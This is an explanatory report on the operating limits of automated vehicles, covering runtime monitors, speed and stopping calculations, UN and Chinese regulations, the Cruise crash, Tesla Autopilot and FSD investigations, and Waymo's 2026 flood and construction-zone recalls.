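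Published error rates for the monitors in commercial cars are hard to find. The most useful recent measurements come from aviation. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing, using 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways absent from its training data. The software was wrong on 20.2% of the images by a strict standard, which required the detected box to overlap closely with the true one.

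Dario and colleagues then added three monitors, each of which could reject an image:

- The domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and tilt with the permitted landing approach.
- The out-of-distribution monitor compared the image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges with the training images, and rejected extreme values.
- The model-scope monitor compared the network's internal values with those it had produced for correct detections in training.

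The first two numerical columns below give shares of all images. The last column follows from them.

| Monitor | Wrong detections rejected | Correct detections rejected | Error rate in the images that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 4.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

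Together the monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and the software was only slightly more reliable on the remaining images than on the full set. The domain monitor did hardly better than rejecting the same number of images at random. It compared the aircraft's position with the written limits as its designers intended, but those limits had little to do with where the software failed. Ryan and McDermid had warned of this problem for road vehicles.

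The written domain in this experiment also required clear daylight and no fog, but the monitor had no weather data, so it could not check for either. When Dario and colleagues added artificial fog to the images, only the other two monitors could react. In the densest fog, the runway software was still right on about 71% of images, but the out-of-distribution monitor rejected about 95% of them. It also missed errors. A moderate "frosted" blur made the software wrong on 39% of images, and the monitor caught only about a sixth of those errors, fewer than rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught.

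The runway detector was small, and the monitors were deliberately simple. They checked each image separately, whereas a car or an aircraft can compare successive frames. Production monitors are probably much better. Still, Dario and colleagues consider the false alarm rate too high for safety-critical use, and a monitor that runs continuously needs a very low rate. Suppose that a car leaves its domain once in 100 hours of driving, and that its monitor runs one check a second and raises a false alarm on one check in 100,000. In 100 hours the monitor runs 360,000 checks, so it raises 3.6 false alarms for every real exit. Developers can remove many false alarms by requiring several alarms in a row before the car reacts, but this slows the response to real exits. At 130 km/h, a car travels 36 metres in each second of delay.

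### Narrowing the domain during the trip

The limits that engineers set may need to tighten during a trip. If a robotaxi's long-range sensor fails halfway across the city, the car can no longer handle all the streets and weather it was designed for. Colwell (2018), in *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, proposed that the vehicle keep a working copy of its domain and shrink it to match its remaining capability. The software then compares current conditions with the reduced domain and chooses a suitable response. A car with a failed sensor might finish a slow trip through side streets, but on a fast road the same failure would put it outside its domain at once. Colwell built a proof of concept on the University of Waterloo's research vehicle.

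Speed is the easiest limit to recalculate, because it follows from how far ahead the system can detect an obstacle. Let *s* be that distance, *t* the system's reaction time and *a* its braking deceleration. A car at speed *v* travels *vt* before the brakes act and *v*²/(2*a*) while braking. It can stop in time if

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) ≤ *s*

Solving for the highest speed gives

*v* = √(*a*²*t*² + 2*as*) − *at*

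With 60 metres of sight, a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 m/s², the square root is √(6.25 + 600), or 24.6. Subtracting 2.5 leaves 22.1 m/s, which is about 80 km/h. If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the limit falls to about 63 km/h. The same formula gives the other rows:

| Sight distance | Top speed, braking at 5 m/s² | Top speed, braking at 3 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
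| 30 m | 54 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 60 m | 80 km/h | 63 km/h |
| 120 m | 116 km/h | 91 km/h |
| 150 m | 131 km/h | 103 km/h |

Sixty metres is also the upper limit of the thickest fog class that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use. Their next class runs from 60 to 244 metres, which at the harder braking corresponds to speeds from 80 to about 170 km/h. A fog class is therefore too coarse to set a speed, and the system needs an estimate of the visibility distance.

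The formula is optimistic in some ways. It assumes the obstacle is stationary, so it fails for an oncoming car on a two-way road. It also uses a single sight distance, although a sensor can detect a lorry from much farther away than a dark tyre in the lane. The braking figure is only an estimate until the car has braked, because the software has to infer how slippery the road is. A cautious developer would use the sight distance for the hardest-to-detect object the car must avoid and the braking figure for the worst surface the domain allows.

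### A domain written into law

Regulators have put this kind of limit into type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale. The main example is the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which covers automated lane keeping systems. These Level 3 features hold a car in its lane and control its speed while the driver does something else. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record.

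The regulation limits the domain to roads where the law bans pedestrians and cyclists and where a physical barrier separates the two directions of traffic. These conditions remove most of the situations that the stopping formula does not cover. The original text also limited the speed to 60 km/h, which on a motorway means congested traffic.

Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes. Switzerland opposed the higher speed because it was already revising its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h, and Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. They had some reason for caution, because a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 36 metres to stop from 60 km/h and 148 metres from 130 km/h.

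Regulation 157 also requires a simple form of runtime narrowing. The manufacturer declares a top speed for the best conditions, and while driving, the system must set a lower maximum based on its sensors' capabilities and the surroundings. It must also keep checking for faults and loss of detection range, and the manufacturer's figure for that range must allow for sensors deteriorating as the vehicle ages.

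As the car approaches the edge of the domain, the system issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. The regulation distinguishes planned events, such as the motorway exit on the route, from unplanned ones, which are unknown in advance but likely to happen at some point. Its examples of unplanned events include road works, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load that falls from a lorry. Any film or game on the car's built-in screens must stop as soon as the demand appears. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to a stop.

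A car needs a long stretch of road to warn its driver and then stop. If the driver gets ten seconds to respond and the car then brakes at a gentle 3 m/s², a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 167 metres before braking and 46 while braking, about 210 metres in all. At 130 km/h the total is about 580 metres. A map can show a motorway exit many kilometres ahead, but a car's own sensors can't usually recognise a fog bank or new road works from 580 metres away.

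When an unplanned event occurs at high speed, the car will often cross the edge of its domain before the handover is complete. Engineers can allow for this by publishing limits that are tighter than what the system can handle. If the stated domain ends at moderate fog, the system should have passed its tests in thicker fog, so that it can drive competently for the ten seconds the driver needs to take over.

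### The newer UN rules

In June 2026 the United Nations' forum for vehicle rules adopted what UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), called the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The rules come in two texts because countries belong to two different treaties. One is a global technical regulation, which each country has to take into its own law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country may decline if it gives its reason in writing. The other is Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's approvals. It is not yet in force. According to the United Nations (2026), it takes effect unless more than a fifth of the parties object by late January 2027, six months after 30 July 2026.

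Regulators choose the roads and the speed under Regulation 157, but under the new texts the manufacturer chooses the domain and has to defend it. According to the law firm Sidley, the manufacturer's description of the domain under the draft global regulation must include geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an explainer from the vehicle security company AutoCrypt, says the system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver within that domain. According to the official session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced*, the drafters rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring after launch than on pass-fail tests.

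This suits a technology whose domains range from airport shuttles to robotaxis, but it makes the job of approval authorities harder, because they have to judge whether a domain makes sense. Working papers on GlobalAutoRegs (2026) show that the drafters postponed a common taxonomy for describing domains, along with rules on remote assistance. The same papers include a European Commission proposal to let assessors run tests inside the domain, at its boundary or outside it. Tests at the boundary seem the most valuable, since the detection problems are all there and manufacturers already have every reason to test thoroughly in the middle.

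According to GlobalAutoRegs, China published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles in July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from July 2027. If the driver of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the system must be able to change lanes while bringing the car to a stop.

### Choosing where to stop

The UN drafters replaced "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", which is more accurate because a car stopped on a busy road can be in considerable danger. Their texts specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how or where. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls for a full stop with the parking brake on and gives four examples: stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway, or driving to the nearest parking spot. A separate proposal from SAE International, listed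 in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would have every system aim for a safe and legal place to stop after leaving its domain, whether or not a person is available to take over.

It is tempting to rank these places from a parking spot down to the current lane and tell the car to reach the best one it can. But a better place usually means more driving by a system that has just failed or left the conditions it was built for. The total risk has two parts:

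Risk of a fallback = risk on the way to the stopping place + (risk per minute while stopped there × minutes stopped)

Here is an example with invented numbers. A car that stops in its lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance per minute of being hit, and help arrives after ten minutes, so the risk is about 1%. Pulling over to the shoulder carries a 0.2% risk of a collision on the way. The danger per minute on the shoulder is a tenth of that in the lane, which adds 0.1% over the ten minutes. The total is 0.3%, so pulling over is much safer. But if a sensor fault makes the move to the shoulder ten times as dangerous, the total becomes 2.1%, and the car should stay in its lane. No fixed ranking of the two options can cover both cases, because which is safer depends on what has gone wrong.

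Braking to a stop in the lane risks a rear-end collision. If both vehicles brake equally hard, the driver behind avoids a collision only if the gap is at least the speed multiplied by that driver's reaction time. At 50 km/h and with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that's 21 metres, more than many city drivers leave. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, describe an earlier simulation by some of the same researchers in which a remotely driven car lost its connection and braked in a straight line on an urban road with a vehicle behind it. The researchers judged this fallback unsafe under the simulation's assumptions. Brettin, Salem and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre performed without regard to the surroundings shouldn't be called "minimal risk", even if it happens to end safely.

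### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing the street at Fifth and Market in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at around 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

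The car was inside its domain the whole time, and a human driver had caused the first collision, but the car's fallback failed. Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a minor side impact, it makes sense to clear the lane, because a stopped car blocks traffic and may get hit again. But a person was under the car, so the only acceptable choice was to stay still.

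In terms of the formula above, the software chose the pull-over as if the risk on the way were small. That risk depended on what the car had hit and where that person now was, both of which the software had to infer. Thousands of pull-over tests on clear roads would not reveal this danger, because it came from an event that the software had misclassified before the manoeuvre began.

Cruise recalled 950 cars the following month and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after certain crashes. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because officials believed Cruise had not been open with them about the dragging. For cars with a driver on board, Regulation 157 now requires the system to respond to any collision that a competent and careful driver would notice, for example by coming to a standstill, and to ask the driver to take over.

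Even this rule seems incomplete, because a car that has stopped on a railway crossing or beside a fire ought to move. It is probably safer for the car to stay still by default after any collision with something the system can't identify, and for a person to decide whether it may move.

### Calling a person for help

Most robotaxi companies have people who can help a car remotely. In remote assistance, the person gives the car information or advice, such as a path around a parked lorry, and the automated system keeps driving. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes the car.

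*Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (Hans and Walter, 2025) compares the two approaches for an autonomous lorry that travels mostly on motorways between depots. A remote assistant can only resolve a static situation, so the lorry first has to stop, which holds up traffic and may create a new hazard. A remote driver can take over while the lorry is moving and could steer it through several miles of road works without usable lane lines. But remote driving needs a fast, steady connection, so gaps in mobile coverage split the area where it can work into separate patches. Remote assistance tolerates a poorer connection. The paper prefers remote driving, which is unsurprising because Hans works for Vay, a company that sells it. Still, the paper seems right that the lorry has to stop before an assistant can help, which means remote assistance relies on the fallback having already gone well.

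Brettin and colleagues raise a problem that affects both kinds of help. Suppose the robotaxi reaches road works outside its domain. It stops and calls an operator, who guides it in, and then the connection drops in the middle of the site. The operator can no longer send commands, and nobody designed the automated system's fallback for these conditions. The car might run into a worker, or brake so hard that the vehicle behind hits it. SAE International's J3016 doesn't directly address remote help outside the domain.

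Companies usually respond by trying to make the connection more reliable. Brettin and colleagues consider sufficient reliability almost impossible to guarantee. Under their approach, a vehicle could accept remote help only where a separate onboard system can still bring it to an acceptable stop after it loses contact. They illustrate this with a use case and have not tested it on the road, but it would give operators a concrete check for each site before anyone guides a car into it. A single lane between concrete barriers, with no shoulder and people working on foot, might well fail that check. The routing software should then treat the road as closed, even if a skilled operator is ready to help.

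## Tesla Autopilot, where drivers were trusted to respect the limits

A robotaxi company can stop its cars from planning routes along a road by deleting it from their map, but Tesla left drivers to decide where to use Autopilot. Autopilot is a Level 2 driver assistance system that combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) that it designed Autosteer for "controlled-access highways", unless the car is also running a separate feature for city streets. Traffic enters and leaves these highways only by ramps, so nothing should cross the car's path. But drivers could turn on Autosteer almost anywhere with clear lane markings.

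The restriction had a good engineering reason. After an early fatal crash, NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers and found that, through the 2016 model year, none had designed its automatic braking to respond to vehicles crossing ahead. This limitation matters little on a freeway, but on a highway with junctions the car depends entirely on its driver when a lorry turns across the road.

### Williston, 2016

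On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S was travelling on US 27A near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot on. An oncoming lorry turned left across the road, and the car drove under its trailer at 74 mph. The impact tore off the car's roof and killed the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, published its findings in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

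US 27A has two lanes in each direction and a wide median, but side roads join it directly. The investigators distinguished hard constraints on Autopilot, which the car enforced, from soft ones, which Tesla only communicated to the driver. The seat belt was a hard constraint, because Autopilot wouldn't start unless the driver had fastened it. The type of road was a soft constraint. Tesla wrote on one page of the owner's manual that Autosteer was for use "only on highways and limited-access roads", which a driver could reasonably take to include US 27A. The wording on the next page covered only roads "where access is limited by entry and exit ramps". The ten pages on driver assistance contained 16 warnings and 4 cautions.

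The car already had most of the information it needed to enforce the rule. It used satellite positioning, commercial map data and cameras that read speed signs to work out the type of road, and it adjusted its top speed accordingly. Earlier in the trip, the driver had used Autopilot on State Road 24, an undivided two-lane road. Tesla's software classed that road as "non-preferred" and limited the car to 5 mph over the speed limit. It classed US 27A as "preferred" and would have allowed up to 90 mph there. The narrower wording in the manual excluded both roads.

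The driver was also not paying attention. He used Autopilot for 37 minutes of a 41-minute trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of those 37 minutes. Above 45 mph, the car first warned him to hold the wheel after one to five minutes without detecting his hands. A United Nations rule adopted around the time of the investigation required lane-keeping systems to warn the driver after 15 seconds.

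The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds before the crash, during which the car would have travelled about 345 metres. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² can stop from 74 mph in about 160 metres. The lorry was not blocking the lane for all of that time, but the NTSB concluded that either driver had enough time to prevent the crash.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It added that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. NHTSA had investigated Autopilot after the same crash and reported in January 2017 that it had found no defect and no incident in which the system failed to perform as designed. NHTSA considered whether Autopilot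 worked as designed, while the NTSB also considered whether Tesla should have let it run on that road. The second question matters more for a domain limit, because a system can work as designed even on roads it was not designed for.

After the crash, Tesla changed the software so that the timing of hands-off warnings depended on the type of road. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings.

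### Mountain View and Delray Beach

On 23 March 2018, a Model X on Autopilot was travelling along US 101 in Mountain View, California, a freeway of the kind Tesla had designed Autosteer for. It steered out of its lane into the paved area between the main road and an exit, and hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 70 mph. The driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, died. The National Transportation Safety Board attributed the crash to the limits of the system and to a distracted driver who relied on it too much.

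The crash in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019 closely resembled the one in Williston. A Model 3 was travelling at nearly 70 mph on US 441, a divided highway with side roads and driveways, when a lorry pulled out across its path. The car went under the trailer and the driver died. He had switched on Autopilot about ten seconds before the crash. This time the board explicitly said that Tesla had contributed to the crash by failing to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

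| Crash | Road | Inside Tesla's stated domain? | Would a block by road type have kept Autopilot off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Divided highway with junctions | No | Yes |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Freeway | Yes | No |
| Delray Beach, 2019 | Divided highway with junctions and driveways | No | Yes |

If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on those roads, the two men in Florida would have driven there by hand. They would have had to watch the road, which would have given both a much better chance of seeing the lorry. Three crashes are too few to show whether a block would make drivers in general safer, since some people also crash when driving by hand on such roads.

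### What the safety board asked for

In its Williston report, the NTSB recommended that makers of Level 2 cars build in safeguards that confine these systems to the conditions they were designed for (H-17-41). It asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify that carmakers had done so (H-17-38). It also asked carmakers for a better way to tell whether a driver is paying attention, because a hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where someone is looking (H-17-42).

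The board sent recommendation H-17-41 to Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Tesla. In February 2020, the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that the first five had replied that they were working on the recommendations, but that Tesla had not replied. Tesla had told investigators that domain limits do not apply to Level 2 systems because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use them. NHTSA had not developed a verification method by then either, which the board listed as another contributing cause of the Delray Beach crash.

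SAE International's definition of Level 2 permits relying on drivers to respect the system's limits. Drivers can also see things that a map leaves out. But they can choose suitable roads only if they know what the system can't do, and the NTSB concluded that the driver in the Williston crash either did not know Tesla's guidance or did not follow it. The board also argued that Level 2 systems have more limitations than highly automated ones, so they need domain limits at least as much. IIHS had similarly argued to NHTSA in 2016 that such systems should enforce their own domains instead of relying on users.

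The NTSB has the better argument, at least for road type. Tesla's cars could already classify roads, so blocking Autopilot by road type would have required better classification but no new sensors. The software counted US 27A as "preferred". General Motors showed in 2017 that a company could sell a system with such a limit when it launched Super Cruise, which allowed hands-free driving only on freeways GM had mapped.

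The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* lists a closing date of September 2024 for H-17-43, which asked two trade associations to tell their members about domain safeguards. The summary lists no closing date for H-17-38 or H-17-41, so both appear to be still open more than nine years after the board issued them.

### Sorting 956 crashes

In August 2021, NHTSA began investigating eleven incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas on Autopilot. In June 2022, it expanded the investigation into an engineering analysis, EA22002. It reviewed 956 crashes, reported through August 2023, that allegedly occurred with Autopilot in use.

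Investigators set aside 489 of these crashes, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). Another vehicle was at fault in 165, and 131 had too little data to judge. In 81, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The test version of Full Self-Driving, a separate Tesla system, was involved in 75, and 37 were miscellaneous. The remaining 467 crashes fell into three groups.

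| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes | Evidence of a domain breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 | In some cases, but there is no count |
| Car lost its grip on a slippery road | 145 | None | Yes, use in conditions Tesla advised against |
| Driver turned off Autosteer by accident while cruise control stayed on | 111 | None | No |

The 145 slippery-road crashes, 31% of the relevant crashes, are the clearest breaches. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) describes them as the use of Autopilot in conditions "outside of Tesla's recommendations". Inattention probably mattered less here, because the cars generally left their lanes almost as soon as they lost grip, so even an alert driver had little time to recover. Blocking Autopilot by road type would not have prevented most of these crashes if they happened on wet freeways.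 The car would have needed to recognise a slippery surface.

The frontal crashes mostly show inattention. For 109 of them, NHTSA could estimate how long the hazard was visible before impact. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. At 70 mph, a car covers about 156 metres in five seconds, and a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 5 m/s² needs about 145 metres to stop. An attentive driver could therefore have avoided many of these crashes. In a partly different set of 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash.

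Some frontal crashes involved both inattention and a domain breach. In a fatal crash in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a turning lorry on a rural highway with cross traffic in Warrenton, Virginia. In March 2023, another Model Y struck a child who was getting off a school bus in North Carolina. School buses do not normally let children off on controlled-access highways, so this car was almost certainly outside its domain too. In both cases, the car met a hazard that Tesla's stated domain would have excluded, and the driver failed to provide the supervision that Level 2 requires. NHTSA did not publish how many of the 211 frontal crashes happened off controlled-access highways, so 31% is best read as the minimum share of crashes that involved a domain breach.

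The 111 accidental overrides came from confusion about what the car was doing. A driver nudged the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, cruise control kept the speed up, and the car drifted off the road. In 43 of the 55 cases that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. This could happen on any road, including one inside the domain.

### What the crash counts can't show

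The mix of crash types depended heavily on how NHTSA collected the cases. Slippery-road crashes were 21% of the relevant crashes in its detailed analysis, which covered 2018 to August 2022, and 43% in the following year, when the agency relied mainly on mandatory company reports and Tesla's own narratives. Drivers may have changed their habits, but such a large change in so short a time more likely reflects the different sources.

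Tesla's data also omits many crashes. Tesla generally receives data automatically only when a crash sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deployed in only 18% of crashes reported to the police in 2021. A damaged antenna or poor mobile coverage can block the data too. In 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of crash reports that Tesla had filed late. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had since fixed (NHTSA, 2025).

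The biggest gap is the number of miles driven with Autopilot on each type of road, which is the exposure term in the risk formula. Without it, one can't calculate how much more dangerous Autopilot is outside its domain. NHTSA published no such figures, although the NTSB had recommended in 2017 that it require manufacturers to report the miles driven with automated systems on. The 145 slippery-road crashes may therefore have come from a tiny share of Autopilot's miles or a large one.

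NHTSA asked other makers of Level 2 cars about their systems, tested some of the cars and concluded that Tesla was "an industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that would operate almost anywhere. When drivers tried to steer a little themselves, Autopilot resisted and then switched Autosteer off, whereas the other systems paused and resumed on their own. The agency thought the name "Autopilot" encouraged drivers to trust the car too much.

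### The December 2023 recall

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 for 2,031,220 cars, nearly every one it had built for the United States with Autosteer. It wrote that Autosteer's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse", but that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. Tesla sent owners the remedy as a software update over the internet.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five problems with Autopilot and the fix for each. The second problem was that drivers could engage the system off the highway. Tesla made the car stricter about the driver's attention when it approached traffic lights or similar controls off the highway, but drivers could still engage Autopilot on those roads. Other fixes were larger warnings, closer monitoring just after the driver turned the system on, and a one-week suspension from using it after three or five forced disengagements,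 depending on whether the car had a usable cabin camera.

The suspension is an enforcement measure, but it penalizes inattention, so a driver who watches the road carefully while using Autosteer on a two-lane road with crossings would not trigger it. Tesla had defined the domain in words and, even after seven years of crashes on roads outside it, chose to supervise drivers more closely instead of enforcing the domain.

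### Whether the remedy worked

On 25 April 2024, NHTSA closed EA22002 and opened a new inquiry, RQ24009. According to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the inquiry would assess whether the remedy dealt with misuse, confusion about the mode, and use in environments Autopilot was not designed for. NHTSA had already found 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed. Three types of crash had continued, with nine frontal crashes, six on slippery roads and five after an accidental override.

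The 20 crashes in about four and a half months show that the remedy did not eliminate these crashes, but not whether or how much it reduced them. NHTSA counted 216 relevant crashes in the year to August 2023, or about 18 a month, so a direct comparison would suggest a fall of roughly three quarters. But the 20 were a preliminary count, limited to cars that already had the update, and Tesla was still sending it out in stages. Tesla had also released updates outside the recall to reduce crashes from skidding on wet roads.

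In a test with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA engineers found no difference in when the warnings began between cars with and without the remedy. The fix for accidental overrides was also optional in cars already on the road, and drivers could turn it off again, even while driving.

About 99% of the cars (2,007,492) had the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). In August 2024, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until 4 September to hand over the last attachments to one of its answers. The agency appears not to have announced a result since, and the inquiry seems to be still open.

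### Full Self-Driving in fog, glare and dust

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is Tesla's more capable driver assistance system. It drives on city streets as well as highways but still needs a supervising driver. Widening the domain this way removes the problem of drivers using the system on the wrong type of road, but conditions that can change during a drive, such as fog or low sun, remain a problem. Since 2021, Tesla has moved from radar and cameras to cameras alone, and it developed software to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver.

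NHTSA began investigating FSD crashes in reduced visibility in October 2024, when it estimated that 2.4 million cars had the system. On 18 March 2026, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering about 3.2 million. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and six more recent incidents for review. In the crashes the agency had examined, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses included further crashes that followed the same pattern, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

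The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began updating the detection software the next day. Tesla estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had already been installed. Tesla also told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, so the agency suspects that there were more than nine.

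An instruction to the driver is weaker still when the company contradicts it. According to Newsday, Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it has repeatedly told drivers that the car can't drive itself and that they must be ready to intervene. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) quotes posts on X that give a different impression. Tesla wrote that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions", and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA asked Tesla whether each statement was accurate.

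The letter also asks which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognise, and how long it takes to alert the driver to the kinds it can. It also asks about a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Tesla may have done this because drivers learn to ignore a warning that sounds too often. But the alert tells drivers that they have reached a limit the car will not enforce, so making it less noticeable weakens the only remaining control.

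Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for all or part of eight of the 24 answers, including those on the crashes, the updates and the alerts. NHTSA does not appear to have announced a finding or a recall in this investigation so far.

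## Waymo robotaxis, where the operator and the regulator set the limits

Waymo owns its whole fleet, and its cars have no drivers who could ignore an instruction, so it can keep them all off a road by changing their limits. In April 2026, it narrowed the limits on nearly 3,800 robotaxis in a single day, whereas Tesla took about two years to get one recall update onto 99% of two million cars. California can impose further limits through conditions on the permits Waymo needs to run driverless cars there, and in November the state used that power to keep them off its freeways.

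### A flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo described the event in its defect report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). CultureMap San Antonio (2026) reported that the storm swept the car away.

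The car's sensors had detected the water, and the mistake was the decision to drive on. Waymo gave no cause, but it said the defect was limited to roads with higher speeds. One likely reason is that a faster car has to judge the water from farther away. With a reaction time of half a second and braking at 3 m/s² on a wet surface, a car needs about 26 metres to stop from 25 mph and about 62 metres from 40 mph. Many human drivers would struggle to judge the depth of a puddle at the longer distance.

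On the same day, Waymo narrowed its "approved scope of operation", the roads and conditions in which it currently lets the system drive. It excluded more of the times and places where a car was likely to encounter a flooded higher-speed road, and enforced this through weather controls and changes to the cars' maps.

Four days later Waymo's internal Safety Board decided on a recall, which the company reported to NHTSA on 1 May. An ordinary recall starts with letters to owners and can take years as they visit their dealers. Waymo owned all 3,791 recalled cars, and all of them had been running under the new limits for eleven days when the company reported the recall. In its letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA listed the narrower scope and the new maps as an interim remedy and told Waymo to file an amended report once it had a final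 remedy.

The interim limits reduced the cars' exposure to floods but did not eliminate it. No map can show which roads will be under water next week, so Waymo had to exclude floods indirectly, by restricting where and in what weather its cars drove. In May, after the new limits had taken effect, a downpour stranded another of its cars in Atlanta, according to CultureMap San Antonio. Limits of this kind will miss some floods and keep cars off some dry roads. Tightening them reduces the misses but also rules out more trips that would have been safe.

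In San Antonio, where Waymo had launched in late February, it suspended the service altogether. Service resumed in September, five months after the flood. By then, Waymo had adjusted its alerts to react faster to heavy rain and updated the software to detect floodwater better and change course. The cars drove around the city without customers for a few weeks before riders could book again.

Waymo also suspended its whole Bay Area service on 18 November because of heavy rain and local flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The operational design domain that Waymo had filed with the state in August covered all rain. The filed domain is therefore an outer limit, and the scope of operation inside it can shrink within hours. A regulator or insurer who wants to know what the cars actually do needs the current scope, which changes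 too fast for a yearly filing.

### Closed freeway lanes, April to June

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in the Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to CyberGuy's *Waymo recalls robotaxis over construction-zone risk*. Its cars had already driven on California freeways for years (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Freeway rides in Miami and Austin followed. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted freeway rides in five of the 13 areas where Waymo operated, while others put the total number of areas at 15.

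In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past signs announcing closed ramps and into work zones that road authorities had scheduled. Waymo's Field Safety Committee, another internal body, began reviewing these events on 20 April, the day of the flood. It restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how the cars learn about and respond to closures. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's chronology.

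On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes where work was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of them, described the car "freaking out" near a merge (The Washington Times, 2026). That month, police also chased a Waymo through a construction zone with a couple on board, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*.

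Waymo said that in some cases the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it had given too much weight to avoiding another hazard on the freeway. For example, when a car was between merging traffic and a line of cones, the software sometimes steered into the cones. This second error resembles the one in the Cruise crash, where the software also misjudged which of two dangers was worse.

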